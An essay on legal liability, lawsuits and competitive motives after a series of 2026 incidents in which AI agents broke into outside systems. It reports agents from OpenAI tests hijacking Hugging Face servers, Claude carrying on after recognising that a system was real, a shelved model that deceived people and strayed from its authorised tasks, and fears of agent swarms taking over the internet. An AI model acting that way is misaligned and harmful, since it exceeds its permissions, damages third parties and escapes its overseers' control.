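Legal scholars have proposed ways round this. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way to govern the developers of large AI models. A summary in The ALI Adviser describes two of the proposals. The first would have courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it, such as theft. The second would let a claimant injured by such conduct go before a jury without further evidence of breach. Hugging Face's case fits both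 proposals closely, since a person who used stolen credentials to copy private code would be committing a crime. But these are recommendations to the courts, and a victim today cannot rely on them.

Others disagree about how much new law AI requires. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, criticises scholars who assume that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability rules. *Acting with AI* (2026) also starts from factors courts already use, including control, authorisation and departure from an assigned task. Under those factors, OpenAI looks more exposed to liability for its hacking tests, where it controlled the whole environment, than for the Medicare agent, which strayed far from a harmless assignment. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence to some kinds of AI harm and different rules to others.

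One alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and Porcaro wants them to treat advanced AI the same way. Weil complained in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that current law requires provable negligence. After the summer's incidents, Weil was still calling for changes to the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). The lawyer Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. If a developer did everything reasonable and its agents escaped anyway, "negligence" would be the wrong word for the accident. The summer's incidents were different because cheap precautions were available.

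### The lawsuits

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, nearly four months before Mensch's interview. The grounds include common-law negligence, strict liability and deceptive trade practices, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). But the complaint is about ChatGPT's effects on its users, including self-harm and violence, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI was careless with agents.

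Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging breaches of consumer protection law, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026). Their suits also deal mainly with chatbots that harm children or mislead adults. But *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they raise the Hugging Face incident too, and that Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of agents.

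The suits that are chiefly about agents rely on laws other than negligence. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest group, sued OpenAI over Hugging Face on 29 September, the day of Mensch's interview. Lotz reports that it used California's laws against unfair business practices and unauthorised access to computers. The four nonprofits also used the unfair-practices law, and Bonta combined it with a claim of public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that the whole community shares. They probably chose these laws because none of them owned the computers that the agents broke into, so they would have struggled to prove damage of their own. Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and for orders requiring OpenAI to end the practices he complains of. A judge could grant both without deciding whether OpenAI was negligent.

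## The calls to slow down and whether they hide failures

OpenAI and Anthropic were careless in at least some of the summer's incidents, whether or not a court ever calls it negligence. Mensch also claims that the American safety debate covers for this carelessness. One way to test this claim is to look at what the people calling for a slowdown asked for and how much they admitted about their own companies while asking.

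### Amodei's September essay

Amodei now favors slowing down, but he thinks the pause that an open letter called for in 2023 made little sense at the time, because developers could not have used the extra time well. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares work on their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

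Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He writes that this has started at Anthropic and elsewhere, and fears that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other reason is the attack on Hugging Face. He concedes that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he worries that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He gives no calculation to support this, but the worry is not fanciful, since OpenAI's agents took over several groups of Hugging Face's machines in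 less than 13 hours.

The first of his plan's three steps is embedded evaluators, independent inspectors who work permanently inside an AI company. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that its evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings.

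Amodei is unusually frank about why evaluators should be let in. Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes him as saying that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors matter only because a government can punish the bank. An evaluator such as METR has no such power. The right to publish its findings still gives it some leverage over a company that sells itself on safety, though much less than the power to impose a fine would.

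In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei also wants governments to make rules, but he writes that laws take time, so companies "can and should voluntarily work together" in the meantime (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*).

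American antitrust law complicates this because it forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, much as it forbids them to fix prices. Amodei therefore asks for a narrow antitrust waiver, a legal exemption that would let rival companies discuss certain safety measures. Governments would have to permit the talks but not take part in them. Some of these measures may not need a waiver. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves the companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Courts would probably accept a shared method for checking that a test network is offline, but they might object to an agreement on how fast to improve products.

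The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and anyone can verify that they comply.

### Who agreed, and how the proposals developed

Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, replied within hours that "Dario is right", which doesn't commit him to anything specific. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and added that this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). Altman also promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic.

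Two days after the essay appeared, Altman said that OpenAI would go ahead without an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but this is only weak evidence of sincerity, since an agreement between competitors can break the law even if everyone who joins it means well.

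Over the following weeks the idea reached the White House, which released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with some of the leading AI companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves other questions open.

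In November, Amodei moved from voluntary measures to proposing legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would have five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He rejected a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable. According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), Anthropic had by then begun to work with embedded evaluators and was already applying a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself.

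On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed instead that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. To pass a limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

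Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each piece that really came next. For a passage of N pieces,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing each time among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A limit would therefore be a value that no developer could go below until it had shown its safeguards were good enough.

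On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of a model's capability, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. The last objection is serious because such training can make a model a much better hacker without improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI attributes some of its agents' behaviour in July to the rewards it had given them.

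The plans changed a good deal between September and December. By December, the two companies were discussing how to measure intelligence, which has little to do with whether staff stop a test when an alarm goes off. Mensch could fairly call this a drift away from the summer's failures, although a rule requiring adequate safeguards could include better isolation and monitoring.

### Two meanings of "cover"

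A cover can hide a failure or excuse it. With *concealment*, the public does not learn what went wrong, or learns it late and in part, while executives talk about something else. An *excuse* works even when everybody knows the facts. The company blames a specific lapse on the technology in general, saying that agents are unpredictable and every developer has this trouble, so nobody in particular did anything wrong.

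If the companies were concealing their failures, victims, journalists and regulators would have to uncover most of them. The companies would keep inspectors out and avoid mentioning their own incidents when they called for a slowdown. If they were making excuses, they would talk about the incidents freely, but mostly as proof of how powerful AI has become. They would say little about the people who decided to continue a test or failed to check a connection, and they might ask for rules that made them harder to sue.

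Good evidence that someone isn't hiding a failure is not always evidence that they aren't excusing it. Amodei, for example, mentions the attack on Hugging Face in his essay, so he is plainly not hiding it, but he might still be excusing it.

### Whether the warnings came first

Amodei was warning about AI's risks before the earliest known break-in by Claude, which dates from April, so he cannot have invented those warnings to cover for the break-ins. He took part in research on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before he founded Anthropic. On 26 January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word warning about imminent risks, as Kahn (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.

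Amodei's next long essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that political institutions are too slow to keep up with AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) dates the essay to 10 June and reports that he wanted the government to have the legal power to block dangerous deployments. This case is less simple because, by then, Claude had entered at least one real system and OpenAI's agents had reached the internet. But Anthropic did not start the search that uncovered its own cases until 23 July, and OpenAI's trouble was not yet public, so Amodei could hardly have been covering for failures he did not know about.

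If Bonta's complaint is right, OpenAI's own warnings about cyberattacks also go back years. That would mean the company did not make up the danger afterwards, but it would also make the danger look foreseeable.

So the warnings were not invented, but the call to slow down came after the incidents, and a company can use an old warning for a new purpose. In June, before any of the break-ins were public, Mensch was already accusing American competitors of a "marketing of fear", and Axios expected Amodei's essay that month to provoke the same charge. Mensch's accusation then was that they used fear to sell products, and by September it had become that they used it to hide negligence. He may have been right both times, but he distrusted his rivals' motives before he had the summer's evidence.

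### Evidence about concealment

Anthropic's handling of its three cases is hard to reconcile with concealment. Nobody outside the company had connected the break-ins with Claude, so Anthropic could probably have kept them secret. Instead it published them a week after it began to search, along with the runs in which the model had recognised that a system was real and carried on.

OpenAI has a worse record on disclosure. Its July announcement left out the early warnings, it said nothing for weeks about the agents that used a German wiki, and it took 83 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare entry. On 13 September, Hendrix (2026) noted in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* that another cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI agents had just made the news, and that it had happened before the one on Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that the company has not disclosed dozens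 of others. OpenAI did publish the most damaging detail itself in August, when it admitted that staff had read the alert of 27 June and let the test continue, but outsiders repeatedly learned of its incidents late, and sometimes from someone else.

This supports a charge of poor disclosure. But Mensch claims that the debate was the cover, and most of OpenAI's silence came before the September debate started. More came out afterwards, so if executives hoped that talk of catastrophe would make people forget the break-ins, it didn't work. The Medicare case became public on 24 September, twelve days after Amodei's essay. Senators of both parties questioned OpenAI about Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that by early October OpenAI was one of four AI companies due to testify under oath on AI safety before the New York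 City Council.

However, readers could easily have lost track of a break-in amid so much AI safety news, whatever anyone intended. Hendrix began that newsletter by complaining that the frenzy of headlines about AI safety had made it difficult to keep up. News of the attack came alongside doomsday discussions inside the companies and Anthropic's own report on how Iran and the Houthis had used Claude. That report was also a disclosure, but an easier one to make, because the wrongdoers were customers and not the company's staff.

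Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September can be a better answer to Mensch than anything the companies published. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Public attention to the risks surged. The industry's sudden agreement came after this warning, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), so the executives may partly have been responding to it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models low-risk.

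The resignation shows that the safety debate included accusations of recklessness against the companies it was said to protect. Mensch and Coxon disagree about nearly everything to do with the pace of AI development, but both told the public that the leading developers were behaving irresponsibly. The resignation does not show that the employer was open, since a company cannot stop its staff from leaving and talking.

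David Robinson's departure from OpenAI, reported in early October, gives Mensch's claim more support. Robinson had led the writing of the company's safety reports and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Few people could know better what those reports left out. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. But Robinson's complaint is about how the company works, and it could be true even if nobody hid an incident. It therefore supports the claim that OpenAI was negligent more than the claim that it covered the negligence up.

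On 28 September, the day before Mensch's interview, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a report that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The second fault resembles what the agents did in July.

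OpenAI thus did itself some harm by telling the public that it had not yet solved the problem. A company that wanted to hide this could have released the model with a vague warning or blamed the delay on something else. But the failure was a flattering one to announce, because OpenAI had caught the fault in time, whereas staff missed one in the case of the 27 June alert. The delay was also short, as the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

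The best evidence that Anthropic kept something from the public concerns the speed of its research, not the break-ins. In November METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated how much AI was accelerating the company's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

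Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress of this kind, which a speed-up can meet if the company observes or expects it. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", which falls short of accepting METR's criticism.

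Understating a danger fits poorly with the claim that Anthropic exaggerates danger to distract people. In his September essay, Amodei cited the August report as an example of how Anthropic informs the public, but he also wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, including at Anthropic. The public learned more about the pace of AI progress from his call to slow down than from the official report.

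Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because outside readers cannot check it and the same evidence would help rivals compete. However, METR had seen the material, and Anthropic did not prevent it from publishing conclusions that were unwelcome to the company. Those conclusions also make it harder to accept the complaint by David Sacks, the White House adviser, that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. Readers got an outside assessment of Anthropic without most of the evidence behind it, which is better than having only Anthropic's word but still far from full disclosure.

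### Evidence about excuses

The second meaning of "cover" fits the record better. Amodei discusses his own company's incidents as well as future risks. But when he gives his reasons for slowing down, he spends most of a long paragraph on the attack on Hugging Face and only half a sentence and a link on Anthropic's cases. He describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. He does not mention there that people at OpenAI had read an alert and let the test go on, or that Anthropic and its contractor had left their test machines connected to the internet. Someone who read only that passage would think the agents were the whole problem.

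Amodei also writes that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as "the failure of one company". This is very close to what Mensch objects to, since treating the failure as the whole industry's makes it easy to forget who approved the test.

Yet Amodei goes on to say that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. He is asking people to expect more of AI companies, which is the opposite of making an excuse. He also had little reason to excuse OpenAI, his largest competitor. The link leads to Anthropic's own account, which places more of the blame on the company's operations than on the model. He may simply have thought the agents' behaviour was the more important lesson for the future, and for an argument about pace it probably is.

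His argument would make a poor legal defence. Under Hand's formula, anyone who believes that escaped agents might soon do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage must assign high values to both the probability and the loss, which makes leaving a connection unchecked harder to defend.

In its August technical account, OpenAI came close to admitting fault. It named particular lapses, such as the missing monitoring and the advice not to stop the run, and said what it had changed. When Bonta sued in November, OpenAI instead pointed to the rest of the industry, which is just the kind of excuse Mensch describes. But that response came seven weeks after he spoke, and companies seldom admit fault in reply to a lawsuit.

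Altman came close to offering a more general excuse in an interview with Politico in early October. "We believe that the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI, he said, according to Stanciuc. He meant hacks, scams and misuse, but not the gravest dangers, such as people losing control of AI. It is not obvious which of these categories would include agents that escape from his own company's tests. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, had expressed the opposite view to Huamani and Chan in September. "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," he said. When an airliner crashes, investigators look for the faulty part or the mistaken decision, and nobody accepts the difficulty of flying as a sufficient explanation.

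An excuse would help the companies most if the law recognized it. Sacks suspected something like this. In the reply to Amodei that Hendrix quotes, he told the developers to stop pretending that they needed "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". His point was that a company that could be sued for a damaging cyberattack already has a strong reason to be careful, and would like the government's approval as protection from lawsuits.

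The suspicion had some basis in Anthropic's case. In October, a draft federal AI bill written by the company leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. States have brought many of the lawsuits against OpenAI, so a company that wanted less scrutiny might well start by overriding state law. But a federal law can override a state's AI-specific rules without changing the ordinary law of negligence.

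By November Amodei had ruled out the protection that Sacks feared. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a developer should answer for the damage it does if it did not "exercise reasonable care", and that obeying AI regulation should not shield it from lawsuits. He also wanted states to be free in most areas to go further than federal law. He thus accepts, for Anthropic and everyone else, the liability standard that Mensch uses to accuse his competitors of negligence. This is easy to write in an essay, and Anthropic may take another view when somebody sues it, but a company seeking an excuse would ask for protection from such lawsuits.

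The calls to slow down would also look like an excuse if the companies making them changed nothing of their own. Sacks told the companies that they needed nobody's permission, and Huamani and Chan agree that in theory they could slow down at any time. OpenAI paused part of its training, cancelled a model, and said that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic let in evaluators and limited its own use of AI to build AI, but Karpf observes that Amodei's concern did not lead him to delay the company's sale of shares. Both companies have done more than they would need to if the calls were only an excuse. But neither has stopped improving its models, and one might expect more from people who fear a takeover of the internet within a year.

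### How the companies answer such charges

Mensch named no company, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to answer him, but both have answered critics who suspect their motives. In September, before the interview, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had long studied the risks of AI, informed the public about them and argued for regulation, even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to suit the companies they govern. The dates support him, but he is defending his sincerity. Mensch is complaining about carelessness, and a company that sincerely fears its own technology can still neglect basic checks.

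In his second essay, Amodei conceded that Anthropic had "made many mistakes" in trying to lead the industry without speeding it up, but said its record vindicated the strategy. Those were mistakes of judgement about how to compete. The open internet connection was a simpler mistake, which Anthropic admitted in July on a page that probably had far fewer readers than Amodei's essays.

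## Whether slowing down would protect the leading companies

Amodei may sincerely fear what AI agents will do next year, but Anthropic may still profit from the rules he proposes. Mistral accused its American rivals of this kind of self-interest months before Mensch accused them of negligence. The charge is plausible for a slowdown that kept every developer at its present level, since OpenAI and Anthropic would stay in front. But it is wrong for one that made only the most capable models wait, which would give companies like Mistral time to catch up.

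### Mistral's charge, from June to September

Mensch's distrust of the large American companies dates back to Mistral's founding. On 12 May 2026, he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into the country's digital dependence that he, Lample and Lacroix had seen an oligopoly forming while they worked for big American companies, and that they founded Mistral to counter it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

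In early June, Anthropic called for a worldwide system in which AI developers could agree to slow or suspend their work without fearing that a rival would pull ahead (franceinfo, *Anthropic, l'un des fleurons de l'intelligence artificielle, suggère à ses rivaux*, 2026). Five days later, franceinfo reported Mensch's attack on the "marketing of fear". He thought OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation only to stop competitors from catching up, and he spoke of "solidifying monopolies".

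Mistral repeated the charge on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay. In the French text in Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026), it accused certain companies of using the moment to strengthen their market position. In the English version quoted by Loeve and colleagues, it said they were "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors". According to Estado de Minas, several technology investors had already accused Anthropic of wanting regulators to freeze a ranking in which it held first place.

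### Whether the fear can be exaggerated and the negligence real

In its September statement, Mistral complained of both a "marketing of fear" and negligence. The first complaint implies that the danger is smaller than the sellers claim, while the second implies that there was a danger and that a careful company would have guarded against it. Mistral also acknowledged that models become powerful actors once they have tools and some freedom to act, and it called this more than a technical risk.

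The two complaints are consistent if they concern different dangers. Mensch can believe that agents do expensive damage by breaking into computers, that cheap precautions would prevent most of it, and that talk of human extinction is overblown. In Hand's formula, he would assign a high probability to a moderate loss and a low cost to the precautions.

But Amodei's argument connects the two dangers. He fears a larger and more capable version of what happened to Hugging Face, and Mensch concedes the features that make this possible when he describes agents as dynamic and says they do things nobody expects. To call the larger fear exaggerated, Mensch needs a reason to think the damage will stay moderate as agents improve. His published remarks don't contain one, unless he is relying on containment to improve at the same pace.

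Mensch's idea that fear is marketing depends on frightening descriptions convincing customers that a product is powerful. The agents in July really were powerful enough to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and Mensch advertises similar abilities. According to Journal du Net, he told the radio station France Inter in October that Mistral's new model, Large 4, could run "for hours and hours" and that the company was only a few months from catching up with the Americans. If he is right about catching up, he will soon have to explain how Mistral will control its own agents.

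### How a company can gain from regulation

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Each company can gain a lot from a favourable rule, so it has good reason to lobby. The cost is spread across so many customers that each loses too little to bother organising against the rule.

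One benefit Stigler had in mind was control over the entry of new competitors. He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, for which trucks were not yet much of a threat. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, so lobbying did not explain everything. For AI, Stigler's theory suggests looking for rules that newcomers would find hard to satisfy, such as a required licence to train a large model.

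Such a rule may also cost the leading company money, but Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why the company might welcome it anyway. If the rule hurts smaller rivals badly enough, they raise their prices or sell less, and the leader can charge more. The leader gains if its price rises by more than its own cost per unit. Unlike selling below cost to drive rivals out, this method doesn't require the leader to lose money first and hope to recover it later.

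Bruce Yandle's article *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how groups with different motives can support the same regulation. Baptists in the American South campaigned against Sunday sales of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited from the ban because it closed the legal shops for a day. The Baptists gave politicians an argument they could repeat in public, so the bootleggers didn't need to lie or even take part in the public campaign.

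AI safety has both Baptists and bootleggers, and Amodei may be both. Yandle's story suggests a way to tell them apart, because the two groups want different things once the ban has passed. Only the Baptists would like the police to arrest bootleggers. Similarly, a developer interested only in its market position would want rules that keep others out, but not inspectors in its own offices who can publish what they find, or lawsuits when its models do damage. Amodei has accepted both of these for Anthropic. But inspections that a large company can easily afford may still burden a small one.

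### Compliance costs and size thresholds

Suppose that a new law costs every AI developer $20 million a year in tests, audits and staff. For a company with $20 billion in revenue and another with $500 million, the burden is

$20 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.1%

$20 million ÷ $500 million = 4%

The smaller company pays forty times as large a share. If it leaves the market or has to charge more, the larger company can more than recover its cost by raising prices slightly over 0.1%, provided it keeps its customers. But the effect on prices may be weak, because the $20 million is a fixed cost. That cost doesn't rise with each sale, so a small company that stays in business has little direct reason to charge more. Such a company would more likely hire fewer researchers and fall further behind.

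Now suppose the law exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less. The larger company still pays 0.1%, while the smaller one pays nothing and has a slight advantage. Once the smaller company reaches $500 million, one more dollar of revenue brings it under the law and costs it $20 million, so it may prefer to stay small for a while or sell itself to a larger company that already complies.

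Existing laws contain thresholds of this kind, but they measure size differently. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, starts at 10²⁶ operations. It reserves its heaviest duties, including a published safety framework, for developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, follows the Californian model.

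A university department or a company of ten people is unlikely to reach either computing threshold. As a rough calculation, if a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10²⁵ operations take 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 7 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million. The Californian threshold is ten times higher, so reaching it would cost $140 million. Salaries, data and failed attempts would add to these figures.

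Mistral is no longer that small. Mensch told the French inquiry that it was spending 1 billion euros on research and development this year and aimed for 1 billion euros in revenue by the end of the year. It can hardly avoid the European threshold with that budget. If it comes anywhere near its revenue target, it would also exceed California's $500 million threshold, so a large enough model would bring it under the heaviest duties in 2027. The thresholds therefore protect Mistral less than they protect newer, smaller companies.

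Yet compliance is a small part of the cost of competing. The hypothetical $20 million would be less than 2% of Mistral's research budget. Mensch also told the inquiry that a one-gigawatt data centre requires $50 billion of investment over five years. Under any law, a company must raise money for chips to reach the frontier, and one that can do so is unlikely to fail because of the audits.

A rule's requirements may matter more than the cost of complying. Suppose a law required developers to monitor how customers use a model and to withdraw it if it proved dangerous. OpenAI could comply at modest cost, but a developer of open-weight models could not comply at all, since it can't recall downloaded copies. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the German company Black Forest Labs, told Loeve and colleagues that "arbitrary thresholds will chill open innovation at or near the frontier". His company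 has an interest in the matter, but the worry about open models is sound, and an exemption for small companies would not resolve it for a developer as large as Mistral.

### Freezes, speed limits and ceilings

A freeze on capabilities could protect the leading companies much more effectively than an expensive audit, because a company can pay for an audit and keep developing its models but can't pay to avoid a freeze. However, people use "slowdown" for several different rules, some of which would have the opposite effect.

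Suppose a leading developer's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a follower's scores 80. Each company gains 5 points a month, so the follower is four months behind. The table shows where they would stand after a year under different rules.

| Rule during the year | Leader's score | Follower's score | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 140 | Remains four months |
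| Both companies stop | 100 | 80 | Remains four months of work, but the follower has lost a year in which it could have passed 100 |
| Neither may gain more than 2 points a month | 124 | 104 | Grows to ten months at the permitted speed |
| Neither may go above 100 | 100 | 100 | Disappears after four months |
| Only the leader slows, to 2 points a month | 124 | 140 | The follower overtakes in the seventh month |

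The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, had the second or third of these rules in mind when he described the American proposal as "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place". He would be right about the effect of either rule. But Altman and Amodei agreed in September to a voluntary effort by the leading developers, and Mistral announced that it would not slow down. That resembles the bottom row. Mensch puts Mistral a few months behind, and Amodei would like an extra year or two for safety research. If the leaders took that extra time and Mistral kept its present speed, Mistral would probably catch up.

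A slowdown protects the leaders only if it binds the companies behind them, which in practice would require legislation. Amodei wants regulation as well as voluntary standards, and who gains would depend on the details of that regulation. A company that has automated little of its research would give up little under his "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The limits Altman and Brockman proposed are closer to a ceiling, which would help the companies behind the leaders until they reached it.

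The 2023 open letter asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model and the most capable on the market, so the pause would have held OpenAI back most. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he set up xAI, and critics suspected him of wanting time to catch up. People could suspect the motives behind a proposed slowdown just as easily when it favoured companies that were behind.

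A ceiling might still benefit the leaders indirectly. If a developer can exceed it by proving that its safeguards are adequate, companies with large safety departments may produce the proof sooner. Because the ceiling would limit models but not construction, a rich company could also keep buying chips and electricity during the pause, and would have more of both than its rivals when the pause ended.

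The leading companies would also have a lot to lose from a long freeze. In June The Next Web put Anthropic's valuation at about $965 billion and Mistral's at 11.7 billion euros, and quoted Mensch admitting that "we do not yet own the best language models". Investors who value a company at nearly a trillion dollars expect it to grow enormously, and much of that growth depends on models that don't exist yet. A long freeze would keep Anthropic ahead of Mistral but might leave it worth less. It would be odd for Anthropic to want one purely for money, unless it expected rivals to overtake it otherwise.

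### Who agreed with Mistral, and why

Politicians, competitors and an academic supported Mistral's accusation within days, but their complaints differed, and a rule that satisfied one of them would annoy another.

Lescure urged France and Europe to speed up so that they could control the risks themselves, according to the Cypriot news agency ΚΥΠΕ's report *Η επιβράδυνση της ΤΝ εξυπηρετεί συμφέροντα μεγάλων αμερικανικών εταιρειών* (2026). He reasoned that a country can't regulate a technology it only imports. His government has an indirect stake in Mistral, so he was also defending an investment.

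German officials focused less on motives. Loeve and colleagues report that the digital ministry considered it unrealistic to stop AI development when Europe needed digital sovereignty. Daniel Abbou, who heads the country's AI industry association, called the debate "irrelevant" for European companies because they had to catch up first. He would be right about a limit set at the frontier, which those companies would not reach for some time, but a freeze on all companies would affect them greatly. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made no accusation about motives and said that the EU's existing rules put it in a position to shape a worldwide response to the dangers.

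Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy software company Proton, called the American proposals "totally self-serving" and thought that the American companies wanted to keep customers dependent on their services. Auphan has a commercial reason to say so, because Proton sells to customers who would rather not depend on American technology companies. Dependence is a real problem for European customers, but it existed before anyone proposed a slowdown and would continue if the American companies developed their models at full speed.

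Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, objected more precisely to "regulatory capture", by which he meant a few large companies defining what is dangerous, choosing their own inspectors and asking for an exemption from competition law. That was a fair description of the voluntary part of Amodei's plan. The remedy would be for a public authority to define the dangers and choose the inspectors, so Kersting was asking for more government involvement.

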